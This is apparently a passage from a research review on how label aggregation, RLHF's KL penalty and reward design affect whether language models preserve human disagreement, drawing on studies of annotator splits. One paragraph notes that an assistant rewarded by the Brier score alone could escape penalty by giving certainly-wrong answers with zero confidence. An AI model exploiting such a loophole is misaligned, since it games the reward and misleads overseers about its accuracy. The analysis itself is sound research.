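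Kordi and colleagues defined difficulty by what language models get wrong. They collected the results of thousands of models on six benchmarks covering science, mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and fitted a formula from educational testing:

P(model answers correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability of model − difficulty of question))

A question is difficult on this scale if only the more able models tend to answer it correctly. The researchers sorted each benchmark's questions into ten equal bins, from easiest to hardest. They trained a model on one bin at a time and compared its accuracy on the other nine before and after the extra training. They repeated this with seven post-trained models.

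The gains shrank as the difference in difficulty from the training bin grew. On a broad test of expert knowledge, training on the easiest bin helped with neighbouring bins, but the benefit faded quickly in the harder half. In distant bins, the trained models sometimes did worse than before, whether they had trained on easier or harder questions. On one set of reasoning tasks, for example, training on the hardest questions made models worse at easy ones. On school science, there was almost no gain in any bin. On arithmetic word problems, transfer was moderate for one family of models but hardly any for the other.

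### Why the two results differ

Kordi and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how difficulty is defined. Human measures of difficulty hardly correlate with their scale on most of the benchmarks. One of the hardest questions for models is a third-grade science question about what happens to a rolling ball if a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. One of the easiest is a college question about classifying an enzyme. A set of questions that is "easy" by school grade therefore contains many that are hard for models, and some of the transfer that Hase and colleagues measured may have been between questions that were equally difficult for the model. Ten bins also allow larger gaps in difficulty between training and test questions than a split into easy and hard, and Hase and colleagues had found weaker transfer from third grade than from eighth.

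The studies also measure success differently. Hase and colleagues divide the gain from training on easy examples by the gain from training on hard ones, whereas Kordi and colleagues report the gain itself. If easy and hard examples each add one percentage point, the first measure is 100% and the second is only one point. Kordi and colleagues also left out the results for training and testing on the same difficulty bin, so their figures do not show how much a model would have gained from training on the hardest questions.

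The models' starting points probably matter too. Hase and colleagues mostly used a base model, which could gain a lot from seeing what kind of answer they wanted. The models that Kordi and colleagues used already knew how to answer questions, so they had less to gain. Putting ten examples in a prompt also doesn't change a model's weights, whereas Kordi and colleagues retrained all the weights and went over the data five times, which can damage existing skills. On one mathematics benchmark, training on the supplied solutions made every model worse, and the researchers had to replace them with solutions that the models had written. Some of the losses in the distant bins may therefore come from the retraining rather than the gap in difficulty.

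Both results are compatible with a modest version of the view. Easy examples can bring out an ability that a pretrained model already has, but they don't reliably improve a model that has already been through post-training, especially when the test questions are much harder than the examples.

### From hard cases to grey-area cases

All of these experiments used questions with an answer key. A model that applies what it learned from small numbers to 1,763 still has to produce a correct answer. The editor's message may need a different kind of output, such as a report that opinion is split, and training only on clear labels provides no examples of that. An internal representation of what is true also doesn't help much if neither "rude" nor "not rude" is simply true.

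A small model shows what clear examples leave open. Give each message a score x, from −1 for plainly polite to 1 for plainly rude, and suppose the editor's message scores 0.1. The model computes:

P(rude) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w × x))

The model learns only w, which controls how quickly its confidence rises on either side of the boundary at zero. The training data contain only messages that score −1 or 1. With w = 4, the model gives the plainly rude messages a probability of 98% and the editor's message 60%. With w = 20, its probabilities for the clear messages are very close to 0% or 100%, and the editor's message gets 88%. With w = 50, the editor's message gets 99%. All three versions put the boundary in the right place and classify every training example correctly, and the training loss is slightly lower for the largest w. So a model can learn where the boundary is from clear examples without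 learning how wide the grey area is.

An experiment by Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2014), in *Difficult Cases*, comes closer to the question, because its contested items were matters of judgement. Twenty students read ten texts and marked whether each new word was related in meaning to an earlier one. The researchers counted a word as clear if at least 17 students gave the same answer, or at least 18 where that answer was "unrelated". They counted it as contested if the majority was smaller but still visible. They then trained a simple classifier on different parts of the data:

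| Training data | Accuracy on clear words | Accuracy on contested words |
|---|---|---|
| Clear words only | 78.1% | 64.3% |
| Contested words only | 62.0% | 62.6% |
| Both | 76.4% | 65.4% |

Clear words were better training data than contested words, even for a test on contested words. Adding contested words to the training data also reduced accuracy on clear ones by 1.7 points, the hard case bias that the same two researchers had predicted. These results support the view, but the advantage on contested words is small. The classifier trained only on contested words answered "unrelated" every time in 24 of 25 runs, so its 62.6% accuracy is roughly what a classifier would score without learning anything. Training on clear words added less than two points. Training on both kinds gave the best result on contested words.

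The scoring used majority labels, so it did not show whether the classifier was less confident about a word that divided the students 13 to 7 than about one they all agreed on. The classifier also had no pretraining and only two measures of word similarity, so its results cannot show whether latent knowledge would help.

The argument extends to grey-area cases only if pretraining teaches a model how people's judgements split, and training on clear labels leaves this knowledge intact and usable. The first assumption is plausible, since the pretraining text includes people arguing about what is rude, and a base model's confidence may already reflect some of that disagreement. The second is doubtful if training on clear labels keeps making the boundary steeper, as it did in the small model above.

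A direct test would adapt the measure that Hase and colleagues used. One model would train only on messages with unanimous labels, a second would train on votes about contested messages, and a third would get no extra training. The test would then compare each model's probabilities for contested messages with the vote shares from a large panel. If the average distance from the panel's shares were 0.30 with no extra training, 0.10 after training on contested votes and 0.15 after training on clear labels, then clear labels would have produced 75% of the improvement that contested votes did. The test messages would have to exclude hard cases that an expert could settle, because a model that couldn't work out the right answer might still match a split vote on them. They would also need a range of splits, since a model that gave every contested message 0.6 could come close on average without distinguishing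 a 60/40 message from an 80/20 one.

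## The view that the training objective, not the labels, removes uncertainty

People who hold this view argue that keeping every vote would not be enough to preserve the uncertainty. Even if the reward model reproduced the 60/40 split on the editor's message exactly, the next stage of training would still push the assistant towards the higher-scoring answer.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of two answers that divide annotators 51 to 49. The first answer gets a slightly higher score, so an assistant trained only to maximise its reward will give that answer every time. They stress that even a perfect reward model would not prevent this, because the scores in their example already reflect the annotators' disagreement correctly.

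### From a 60/40 vote to a 98/2 assistant

Suppose that the assistant can reply to the editor's question only with "rude" or "not rude", and that 60% of annotators prefer the first reply. Under the formula that links a reward model's scores to people's choices, known as the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap is the logarithm of the odds:

ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405

The usual RLHF penalty for drifting from the earlier model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, multiplied by a strength β that the developers choose. Let p be the probability that the assistant says "rude" and p₀ the same probability before this stage. Training maximises:

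0.405 × p − β × [p × ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))]

The maximum is where the slope is zero:

0.405 − β × [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀))] = 0

Rearranging gives:

p/(1 − p) = p₀/(1 − p₀) × e^(0.405/β)

So training multiplies the starting odds by e^(gap/β). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same result for any number of possible answers. The table applies it to the editor's message:

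| Penalty strength β | "Rude" after training, from a 50% start | From a 60% start | From a 10% start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 69% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 77% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 92% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 99% | 86% |
| 0.05 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 99.7% |

Of these combinations, only a 50% start with β = 1 reproduces the votes. A model that already output "rude" 60% of the time, perhaps because it had learned the split in pretraining, ends up at 69% even with β = 1, because the preference counts twice, in the starting point and in the reward. With a soft label of 0.6, by contrast, cross-entropy is lowest when the model outputs "rude" 60% of the time, wherever it starts.

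The table also suggests that better labels might achieve little when the penalty is weak. Majority votes from panels of five roughly double the score gap. With β = 0.1 and an even start, the assistant would then say "rude" 99.95% of the time, against 98.3% with faithful labels, and few users would notice the difference. With β = 1 the figures are 68% and 60%, so label quality matters more when the penalty is strong.

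The penalty never removes an answer completely, but it can leave one with almost no probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every answer with some probability at the start keeps some at the optimum. With β = 0.05 and both answers equally likely at the start, "not rude" keeps a probability of 0.03%. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a similar result for training in which the automatic checker sometimes makes mistakes. Without a penalty, the probability of a bad answer goes to 0 or 1, while any positive β keeps it between the two, though possibly very close to one of them. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards a single answer to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty opposes but does not change.

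Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over many responses, which is equivalent to setting β = 1 and starting from equal probabilities. Applied directly, this made a small model produce unreadable text, because most possible strings of tokens are gibberish and the bonus rewards them too. A version restricted to natural-sounding text brought two models 29% and 41% closer to their reward models' preferences than standard RLHF did, on the researchers' measure of distance. They want this matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer, because an assistant that matched its annotators on an arithmetic question would reproduce their mistakes.

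The derivation assumes that training reaches the optimum and that the model can represent any set of probabilities. Real training often stops earlier, which Xiao and colleagues say reduces the bias without removing it. The derivation therefore shows which way training pushes a model's probabilities, but only measurements before and after post-training can show how far they have moved in real models.

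### Rewards for right answers and rewards for honest confidence

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards leads to the same place by a shorter route. Suppose a team has many messages like the editor's and stores one random annotator's answer for each, so that "rude" is the stored answer 60% of the time. The assistant earns 1 for matching the stored answer and 0 otherwise. If it says "rude" with probability p, its average reward is:

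0.6 × p + 0.4 × (1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2 × p

The expected score rises with p until p = 1, where the model always says "rude". This scores 0.60, while copying the annotators' proportions scores only 0.52. The best strategy is therefore to ignore the minority, even though the labels are as faithful as single votes can be.

A right-or-wrong reward can also narrow the range of right answers a model gives. If several responses earn the full reward, a model that varies among them earns no more than one that always gives the same one. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that a very weak KL penalty should in theory preserve the starting model's proportions among the right responses. But he argues that real models can't match this ideal exactly, and that training for correctness then favours a few safe responses. In his example, three of five possible responses are right.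 One candidate model nearly keeps the original proportions and is right 93% of the time, while another gives a single response 88% of the time and is right 98% of the time. Once β, the weight on the penalty, falls below about 0.06, the second model scores higher. He also notes that some recent work drops the penalty.

The outcome changes if the assistant has to state its confidence and the reward depends on it. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If the assistant says "rude" with confidence q, its average penalty is:

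0.6 × (1 − q)² + 0.4 × q²

The slope is zero where 0.8q = 1.2(1 − q), which gives q = 0.6. The assistant does best by reporting the actual split. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine the two rules by subtracting the Brier penalty from the right-or-wrong reward:

| Answer and stated confidence | Average right-or-wrong reward | Average combined reward |
|---|---|---|
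| "Rude", 100% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| "Rude", 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| "Not rude", 40% | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| An irrelevant word, 0% | 0 | 0 |

The right-or-wrong reward is the same for the first two rows. The combined reward differs between them and still favours the likelier answer, and Damani and colleagues prove that this holds in general. They kept the right-or-wrong part because, as the last row shows, an assistant judged on the Brier score alone could avoid any penalty by giving answers that are sure to be wrong and reporting no confidence in them.

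With a logarithmic penalty instead of the Brier score, "rude" at 60% would receive a reward of about −0.07, less than the irrelevant word. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) identifies a weakness in the Brier version too. The reward for being right can disappear, because right and wrong answers receive the same reward at 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues tested the combined reward on a model with 7 billion parameters and 20,000 trivia questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. The model trained on the combined reward was about as accurate as one trained on the right-or-wrong reward (62.1% against 63.0%), but its expected calibration error was much lower (0.03 against 0.37). On six other sets of questions, its error averaged 0.21, against 0.46 for the other model. Both models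 were trained with the same answer key, so this is good evidence that the reward rule affects confidence independently of the labels. The missing paragraphs also resemble missing context. However, each question had one stored answer, and the model learned to predict whether its own answer would match it, which is different from predicting how people's answers would divide.

Reinforcement learning can preserve a split in the labels even when the assistant doesn't state its confidence in words. *SanSi* (2026) describes a reward that subtracts the probability the model gave to its answer. If 60% of the labels are "rude" and the model answers "rude" with probability 0.9, the average reward is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 for "rude" and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 for "not rude", so training shifts probability towards "not rude". The shift stops when the probability of "rude" reaches 0.6, where both answers have an average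 reward of zero. In three training runs, this reward gave slightly lower calibration errors than ordinary supervised training, with similar accuracy.

These results weaken the claim that labels don't matter. The assistant learns to report 60% confidence only because the stored answers vary across messages as individual annotators' answers do. If the team stored majority answers instead, an assistant rewarded for honest confidence would earn the most by reporting the same inflated figure that a classifier learns from majority labels.

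### Reward models and divided annotators

The algebra so far is for an assistant with a perfect reward model. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined whether actual reward models capture disagreement between annotators. They obtained the individual votes behind two datasets that had previously been available only with combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each judged by four annotators. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five annotators, and its standard release leaves out pairs with high disagreement.

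They counted a pair as split if annotators preferred different responses, unless nobody had more than a slight preference. By this measure, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 were split. From a sample of split pairs, they identified ten causes, several of which could apply to the same pair:

| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt allows more than one interpretation | 20% | 22% |
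| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of claimed inability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

One pair of responses answered whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One was 356 words long and the other 53, and neither length is a mistake. The last row covers flawed responses whose flaws some annotators missed or thought less serious, and it doesn't measure annotator error either.

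Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on each dataset, once with majority labels and once with every annotator's label as a separate example. The next table gives the average probability that a reward model assigned to whichever response it favoured, so the lowest possible value is 50%:

| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
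|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Annotators split | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Annotators split, with strong preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |

Training on all the labels made the models less certain, as expected from the earlier arithmetic about majority votes. But their certainty fell by similar amounts on pairs where labellers agreed and pairs where they split, so it still hardly differed between the two.

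This finding supports the view less directly than it may seem to. The Bradley–Terry loss would have been lower if a model had given the agreed pairs 95% and the split pairs 55%, so the objective favoured distinguishing them. Before any reinforcement learning took place, the models had already failed to learn the difference from their data, so it was missing from the scores and no choice of β could have restored it.

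### Hidden context and a spread of scores

A single score per response also has a limit that more data would not remove. If two responses get equal scores, annotators may have found them equally good, or half may have loved the first and half hated it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) attributes such cases to hidden context, meaning anything that influences an annotator's choice but is not part of the reward model's input. It includes who the annotator is, which instructions they followed and what they assumed about the situation, such as the different histories five people imagine between the two Wikipedia editors.

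Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on university admission. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users each lose 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant and the other 20% each gain 20. Mentioning it produces an average gain of 3.2 units, but users would vote 80 to 20 against it. If the chatbot was equally likely to mention the grant or leave it out before RLHF, then RLHF with β = 0.1 would make it about a million times more likely to leave the grant out than to mention it.

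Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data on random pairs, standard preference learning ranks responses by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons each response wins against the alternatives. They also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, because a comparison records which response someone preferred but not by how much. For example, a team could keep every vote about the Pell Grant and still not know that the minority cared far more.

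Their partial remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores. In one version the reward model predicts a mean and a standard deviation, and the probability that people prefer A to B is:

Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(SD of A² + SD of B²))

Φ converts the ratio into a probability using the normal distribution. A 60/40 vote corresponds to a ratio of about 0.25, which could come from a difference in means of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1, or a difference of 2.5 with a combined spread of 10. The votes on one pair can't distinguish these cases, but comparisons with other responses can help, because a response that some annotators love and others hate will lose fairly often even to mediocre ones.

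They tried this on a dataset in which annotators had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness, without telling the reward model which was which. The text could explain 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 for the two combined, so the method had detected the hidden context. They also ranked responses by the 1st percentile of their scores, which penalises responses that divide people. On prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. The better version that ranked by the 1st percentile did so 13% of the time, but was two percentage points less accurate at judging helpfulness.

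Zhang and colleagues adapted the idea to use ties and the strength of each preference as well as its direction. They used AUROC to measure how well a reward model could pick out split pairs. AUROC is roughly the chance that the model ranks a random split pair as more divisive than a random agreed pair, so guessing gives 0.5. Single-score models trained on these datasets got between 0.44 and 0.49, while the best distributional models got 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.648 on HelpSteer2, a gain of about 0.16 on each. A model with an AUROC of 0.65 still gets the order wrong about a third of the time. Some of the gain came from richer labels, since the original method, which ignores ties and strength of preference, reached only 0.549 on MultiPref.

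Even with a better reward model that predicts a range of scores, reinforcement learning needs one number for each response, so developers must choose how to reduce the range. Using the mean again ignores the disagreement among people, whereas using a low percentile steers the assistant towards responses that few people strongly dislike.

### Prompts with several acceptable answers

Asking annotators to choose between responses can itself create a winner. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead asked participants in Malaysia to judge whether each response was acceptable on its own. Their opening example is the date of the country's independence. Either 1957 or 1963 can be a reasonable answer, because the Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957 and Malaysia was formed in 1963 with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore.

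Chua and colleagues asked twenty participants to judge three responses to each of 107 prompts, with three people per prompt. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority. The third response was the single winner on only 14 prompts but was acceptable to a majority on 73. They conclude that choosing one winner discards answers that people widely accept.

The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If each judgement had been an independent draw with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-supported responses. Ties also affected the count of winners, because an arbitrary rule picked the winner for the 44 prompts that had no unique one. The written reasons are more informative. In a question about using Malay at a private company, for example, all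 three participants accepted a pragmatic answer, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between national identity and office norms.

The study did not train a model, but its format suggests a different reward, one that scores all acceptable responses equally. The assistant would then have no incentive to shift from one acceptable answer to another. By Dymetman's analysis, a weak KL penalty would keep the starting proportions among those answers, at least in theory.

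### Whether an assistant has to choose anyway

One reply is that an assistant gives each user one response. Someone who asks whether the editor's message is rude gains nothing from an assistant that says "rude" to six users in ten and "not rude" to the other four. Giving everyone the more likely answer is more consistent, and more users will agree with the answer they get.

This is a good objection to treating random variation in answers as a goal, but a single response can still convey uncertainty. The assistant could tell every user that the message might come across as an accusation, though many readers would take it as a plain question.

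RLHF can produce such an assistant if the response that describes the split gets the highest score. If that response is added as a third option and 70% of annotators prefer it to a flat "rude", training from an equal start with β = 0.1 would lead the assistant to choose it more than 99.9% of the time. If 55% of annotators preferred the flat "rude" instead, the share of the response that describes the split would fall from a third to about 12%. The objective amplifies whatever preference the annotators have, including a slight preference for directness. It removes variety between responses, but the response it favours can still express doubt if doing so is rewarded.

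Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence about which responses score well when a language model is the judge. On ambiguous prompts, their judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to those that asked for clarification. In a small set of real requests where one of the competing models had asked the user a question, that response lost five times out of six. Training on such judgements would tend to reward an assistant for describing both readings of the editor's message rather than for asking what had happened between the two editors.

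## Whether disagreement between annotators is error or information

Describing two readings of the editor's message is helpful only if both are defensible. If the two annotators who voted "not rude" had misread it or clicked the wrong button, the majority label would be right, and training the assistant on a soft label would teach it their mistakes. People who argue that single labels teach false certainty assume that many splits are informative, while those who think clear cases are enough treat many of them as noise.

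### What each account predicts

If every item had one right label and each annotator made a mistake 10% of the time, a hundred annotators would split about 90 to 10 on every item, and a 50/50 split would almost never occur. Adding annotators would make the right label obvious, and choosing more careful ones would shrink the minority. If splits carry information instead, they should differ from item to item, a new panel should reproduce them, and many should remain after careless annotators are removed.

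A reproducible split doesn't prove that both answers are defensible, since two panels could divide the same way over a hard question with one right answer, such as whether 1,763 is prime. Gruber and colleagues describe a related circularity: people take disagreement as evidence that a task is subjective, then cite its subjectivity to justify treating the disagreement as legitimate. Vote counts can rule out random slips, but researchers also need to know annotators' reasons.

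### Fifty raters, then a hundred

Most of the evidence comes from natural language inference, a task in which annotators read two sentences and decide what the first implies about the second. If a woman is standing on a beach with her feet in the water, she must be outside ("entailment"), she cannot be in her living room ("contradiction"), and her hair may or may not be brown ("neutral").

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, showed 50 raters each of 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets. The raters moved a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true". After removing unreliable raters and unusable ratings, the researchers had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. They set aside ten ratings per pair and fitted the rest with both a single bell curve, which represents one answer plus noise, and a mixture of several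 curves. The mixture usually predicted the ten unseen ratings at least as well as the single curve. Most pairs showed consensus around one answer, but in 20% of them the mixture had a second cluster with more than a fifth of the weight. Some of that 20% may not reflect two distinct opinions, because two curves can also fit one lopsided cluster better than a single curve does.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also tested whether missing context explained the disagreement. Raters compared two words, two sentences containing those words, or a full paragraph and a sentence. The variance of their ratings rose with context, from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. For example, raters largely agreed that "boating" might or might not involve picnicking, but they diverged after reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call this result preliminary because longer texts are also more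 tiring to judge.

*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 votes on each of 4,645 items. About two-thirds of the items came from two standard inference datasets, SNLI and MNLI, and the researchers chose only those on which exactly three of the original five annotators had agreed. The rest came from a related task with two possible answers.

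When 100 new annotators labelled each item, the majority label changed on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. Chance alone could produce changes on this scale. If 70% of people favour one of two labels and a panel of five splits three to two, the less popular label wins 30% of the time. One photo caption described a woman on a bench wearing headphones. Three of the five original annotators thought it followed that she was listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose "neutral". On another caption, which described someone gliding with a huge parachute, the new annotators split exactly 50/50 over whether the person was "falling to safety".

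Nie and colleagues then gave 200 items from each of the three sources to another 100 annotators. On a measure where 0 means identical splits, the old and new votes differed by between 0.04 and 0.07, about as much as two random samples of 100 people from the same population would. The splits therefore depended on the items rather than on who happened to vote, which is strong evidence against random slips as the main cause.

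### Ten reasons for a split

Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, looked for the causes of these splits in 450 MNLI items from ChaosNLI. An item could have more than one cause:

| Source | Cause | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence meaning | The second sentence is likely but not certain | 165 |
| | A word is vague or has several meanings | 124 |
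| | The first sentence hints at something without stating it | 24 |
| | Typos or fragments obscure the meaning | 22 |
| | The first sentence takes something for granted | 12 |
| Guidelines | The sentences may be about different people or events | 75 |
| | The second sentence is a question | 15 |
| | The answer depends on which time the sentence refers to | 12 |
| Annotators' habits | They overlook a small addition | 51 |
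| | They accept a sentence because it repeats the same words | 8 |

Uncertain meaning is the largest group, as we would expect if disagreement is information. The other two groups show that a stable split can also come from a fault in the annotation process. For example, annotators had to say whether "What is the place of virtue?" was true given "Where is art?", and 59 chose "neutral" while 40 chose "contradiction". A question is neither true nor false, so their votes reflect how people handle an instruction that doesn't fit the item.

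Annotators who share a habit can agree on a wrong label. In one example, they judged whether a first sentence entails a second. The first gives the share of a hospital company's beds that are empty, and the second repeats the figure and adds "said the report". The first never mentions a report, yet 97 of 100 annotators chose "entailment". Under a strict definition of entailment that label is wrong, and adding more annotators would not correct it.

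Two trained linguists worked out these causes by reading the sentences. Jiang and de Marneffe acknowledge that it is hard to know what annotators had in mind.

### Asking annotators to check their own reasons

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tried to separate errors from legitimate disagreement by having annotators review the reasons for their labels. Four annotators gave one or more labels to each of 500 MNLI items from ChaosNLI and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, the same four saw all 1,933 reasons without names, including their own, and judged whether each made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label on an item as an error if none of the annotators who had given it endorsed their own reason for it.

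In one item, the first sentence says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neutral" because the first sentence gives no upper limit, and both stood by that reason. A third chose "contradiction" because it gives the price in cents, not dollars, but later rejected this reason, although two of the others accepted it. The fourth chose "entailment", and all four annotators rejected the reason given for it.

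| | Before checking | After checking their own reasons | After colleagues' checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons that remain | 1,933 | 1,712 | 1,601 |
| Different labels per item | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| Agreement (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The last column shows the labels that remain when at least two of the other three annotators must approve a reason, whatever its writer thinks. Annotators' checks of their own reasons removed roughly a third of the labels beyond the first on each item, and colleagues' checks removed more than 60%. On 188 of the 500 items, annotators judged at least one of their own labels to be an error. So even in data chosen for its disagreement, soft labels made from the raw votes would include many answers that the annotators themselves would withdraw.

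Which column to trust depends on what counts as an error. An annotator who rejects an earlier reason may have been persuaded by a better one rather than corrected a mistake, and an annotator who misread a sentence may misread it again. Colleagues can catch a repeated misreading, but their majority can also overrule an unusual reading that is defensible. The middle column is probably the better estimate of genuine disagreement because it does not require others to approve, and by that measure much of the variation is real.

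### Wrong labels and careless annotators

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, provide the best-known evidence of plain error. They searched ten widely used test sets with an algorithm that flags labels that are implausible given a model's predictions. Five workers then checked each flagged item, except in the two largest sets, where only a sample of flagged items was checked. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers endorsed it. On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong; this is a minimum because nobody checked the unflagged items.

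The checkers' votes show that "wrong" covers different things:

| Test set | Labels counted as wrong | Of these, checkers agreed on one other label | Of these, checkers reached no majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.15% | 67% | 13% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5.83% | 49% | 21% |
| 20news (posts sorted by topic) | 1.09% | 27% | 52% |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 3.90% | 41% | 59% |
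| IMDB (film reviews) | 2.90% | 24% | 76% |

In the remaining cases, a majority thought that both labels applied or that neither did. For film reviews, the checkers agreed on a correction for only 173 of 725 suspected errors, and those 173 make up 0.7% of the test set. Many of the others look ambiguous, such as a review that praises the acting and complains about the plot. The audit is therefore good evidence that photographs are often labelled wrongly, but weaker evidence that judgements of tone are.

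Careless work is also a problem. Before anyone could vote on the SNLI and MNLI items in ChaosNLI, they had to answer five easy questions correctly, and 39.9% failed. Nie and colleagues later blocked 14.1% of workers for poor accuracy on further easy questions, given first as practice and then mixed in with the real ones. Not everyone who failed the first test was careless, since the accepted workers eventually averaged about 92% on easy questions, and a person with that accuracy would fail a five-question test about a third of the time. But without such a test, the team would probably have collected many worthless votes. The disagreements in ChaosNLI are persuasive partly because they remained after this screening.

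### Whether the same people keep disagreeing

A 60/40 split gives a soft label of 0.6 whether the annotators disagree with each other or are each torn. In the first case, 60% of annotators would always call the editor's message rude and the rest never would. In the second, every annotator would call it rude six times out of ten. If the team repeated the question after everyone had forgotten their first answer, all the annotators would give the same answer in the first case, but only 52% would in the second (0.6² + 0.4²).

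Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used the VariErr dataset to estimate how much disagreement comes from items, from annotators and from passing lapses. When they treated the consensus label as correct, error rates varied more between items than between annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale). When they counted as errors only the labels that annotators later rejected themselves, error rates varied more between annotators (1.19) than between items (0.05). Annotators were also less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous items, even though those labels differed from the consensus more often.

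Chew and colleagues conclude that a model in which each annotator has a consistent interpretation fits the data better than one with a single truth. Their analysis of how annotators judged one another's reasons supports this only in part. If the annotators formed camps, certain pairs should have approved of each other's reasons unusually often. The variance due to such pairings was 0.23, compared with 0.94 for differences between items and 1.16 for differences in how strict each judge was. The evidence, which comes from only four people, is therefore stronger for stable differences in strictness than for camps with different interpretations.

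Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, tried to recognise four annotators from their labels and the reasons they gave. A classifier identified the writer of a single answer about 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Given the average of 50 answers by one person, it was right 96.4% of the time. The annotators had lasting habits, but some were habits of writing. Features such as length and the use of words like "might" were enough to identify the writer of a single answer half the time. The labels differed too, with one annotator choosing "neutral" most often and another "contradiction". This stability rules out momentary lapses as the explanation, but an annotator with a lasting misunderstanding would also be consistent.

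### When the dissenters belong to a group

Stable differences between annotators matter most if they follow group lines. Suppose 20% of possible annotators belong to a group that a joke is about, and 90% of them find it offensive, compared with 30% of everyone else. Overall, 42% of annotators would find it offensive. A majority vote of five would label the joke "offensive" 35% of the time, and a vote of 25 only 21% of the time. About a third of the five-person panels would include nobody from the group. Adding annotators makes the label reflect the overall majority's opinion more reliably, but it also makes the label less likely to reflect the group's near-unanimous judgement.

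A hypothetical soft label of 0.42 shows that 42% of annotators objected, but not who they were. The label would be the same whether the objections came mostly from one group or from 42% of every group. To tell these cases apart, a team has to record which annotator gave which answer and something about each person. Jiang and de Marneffe note that datasets often omit annotators' identities. The group could also be one that shares moral values rather than a demographic background.

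### Telling error from information in a new dataset

Disagreement about handwritten digits and everyday objects is probably mostly error, or a sign that the picture is unclear. Most inference items have a consensus, and the contested ones contain both genuine differences and many mistakes. Judgements of rudeness and offence probably contain more genuine difference, because people can agree about what a message means and still judge it differently. This last claim has less direct support, because the check in VariErr covered inference, not rudeness.

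A dataset builder can run similar checks on a sample. In *More Labels or Cases?*, Gruber, Hechinger and colleagues (2024) assumed that each SNLI item in ChaosNLI had one true label and tried to recover it from the votes. Their estimates worked reasonably well with a few items and many votes on each, but even under that assumption they failed with many items and few votes. The builder should therefore choose perhaps 100 contested items and collect dozens of votes on each from annotators who have passed a test on easy ones. Some items will turn out to have nearly unanimous votes, as the one about the headphones did, and can have a single label.

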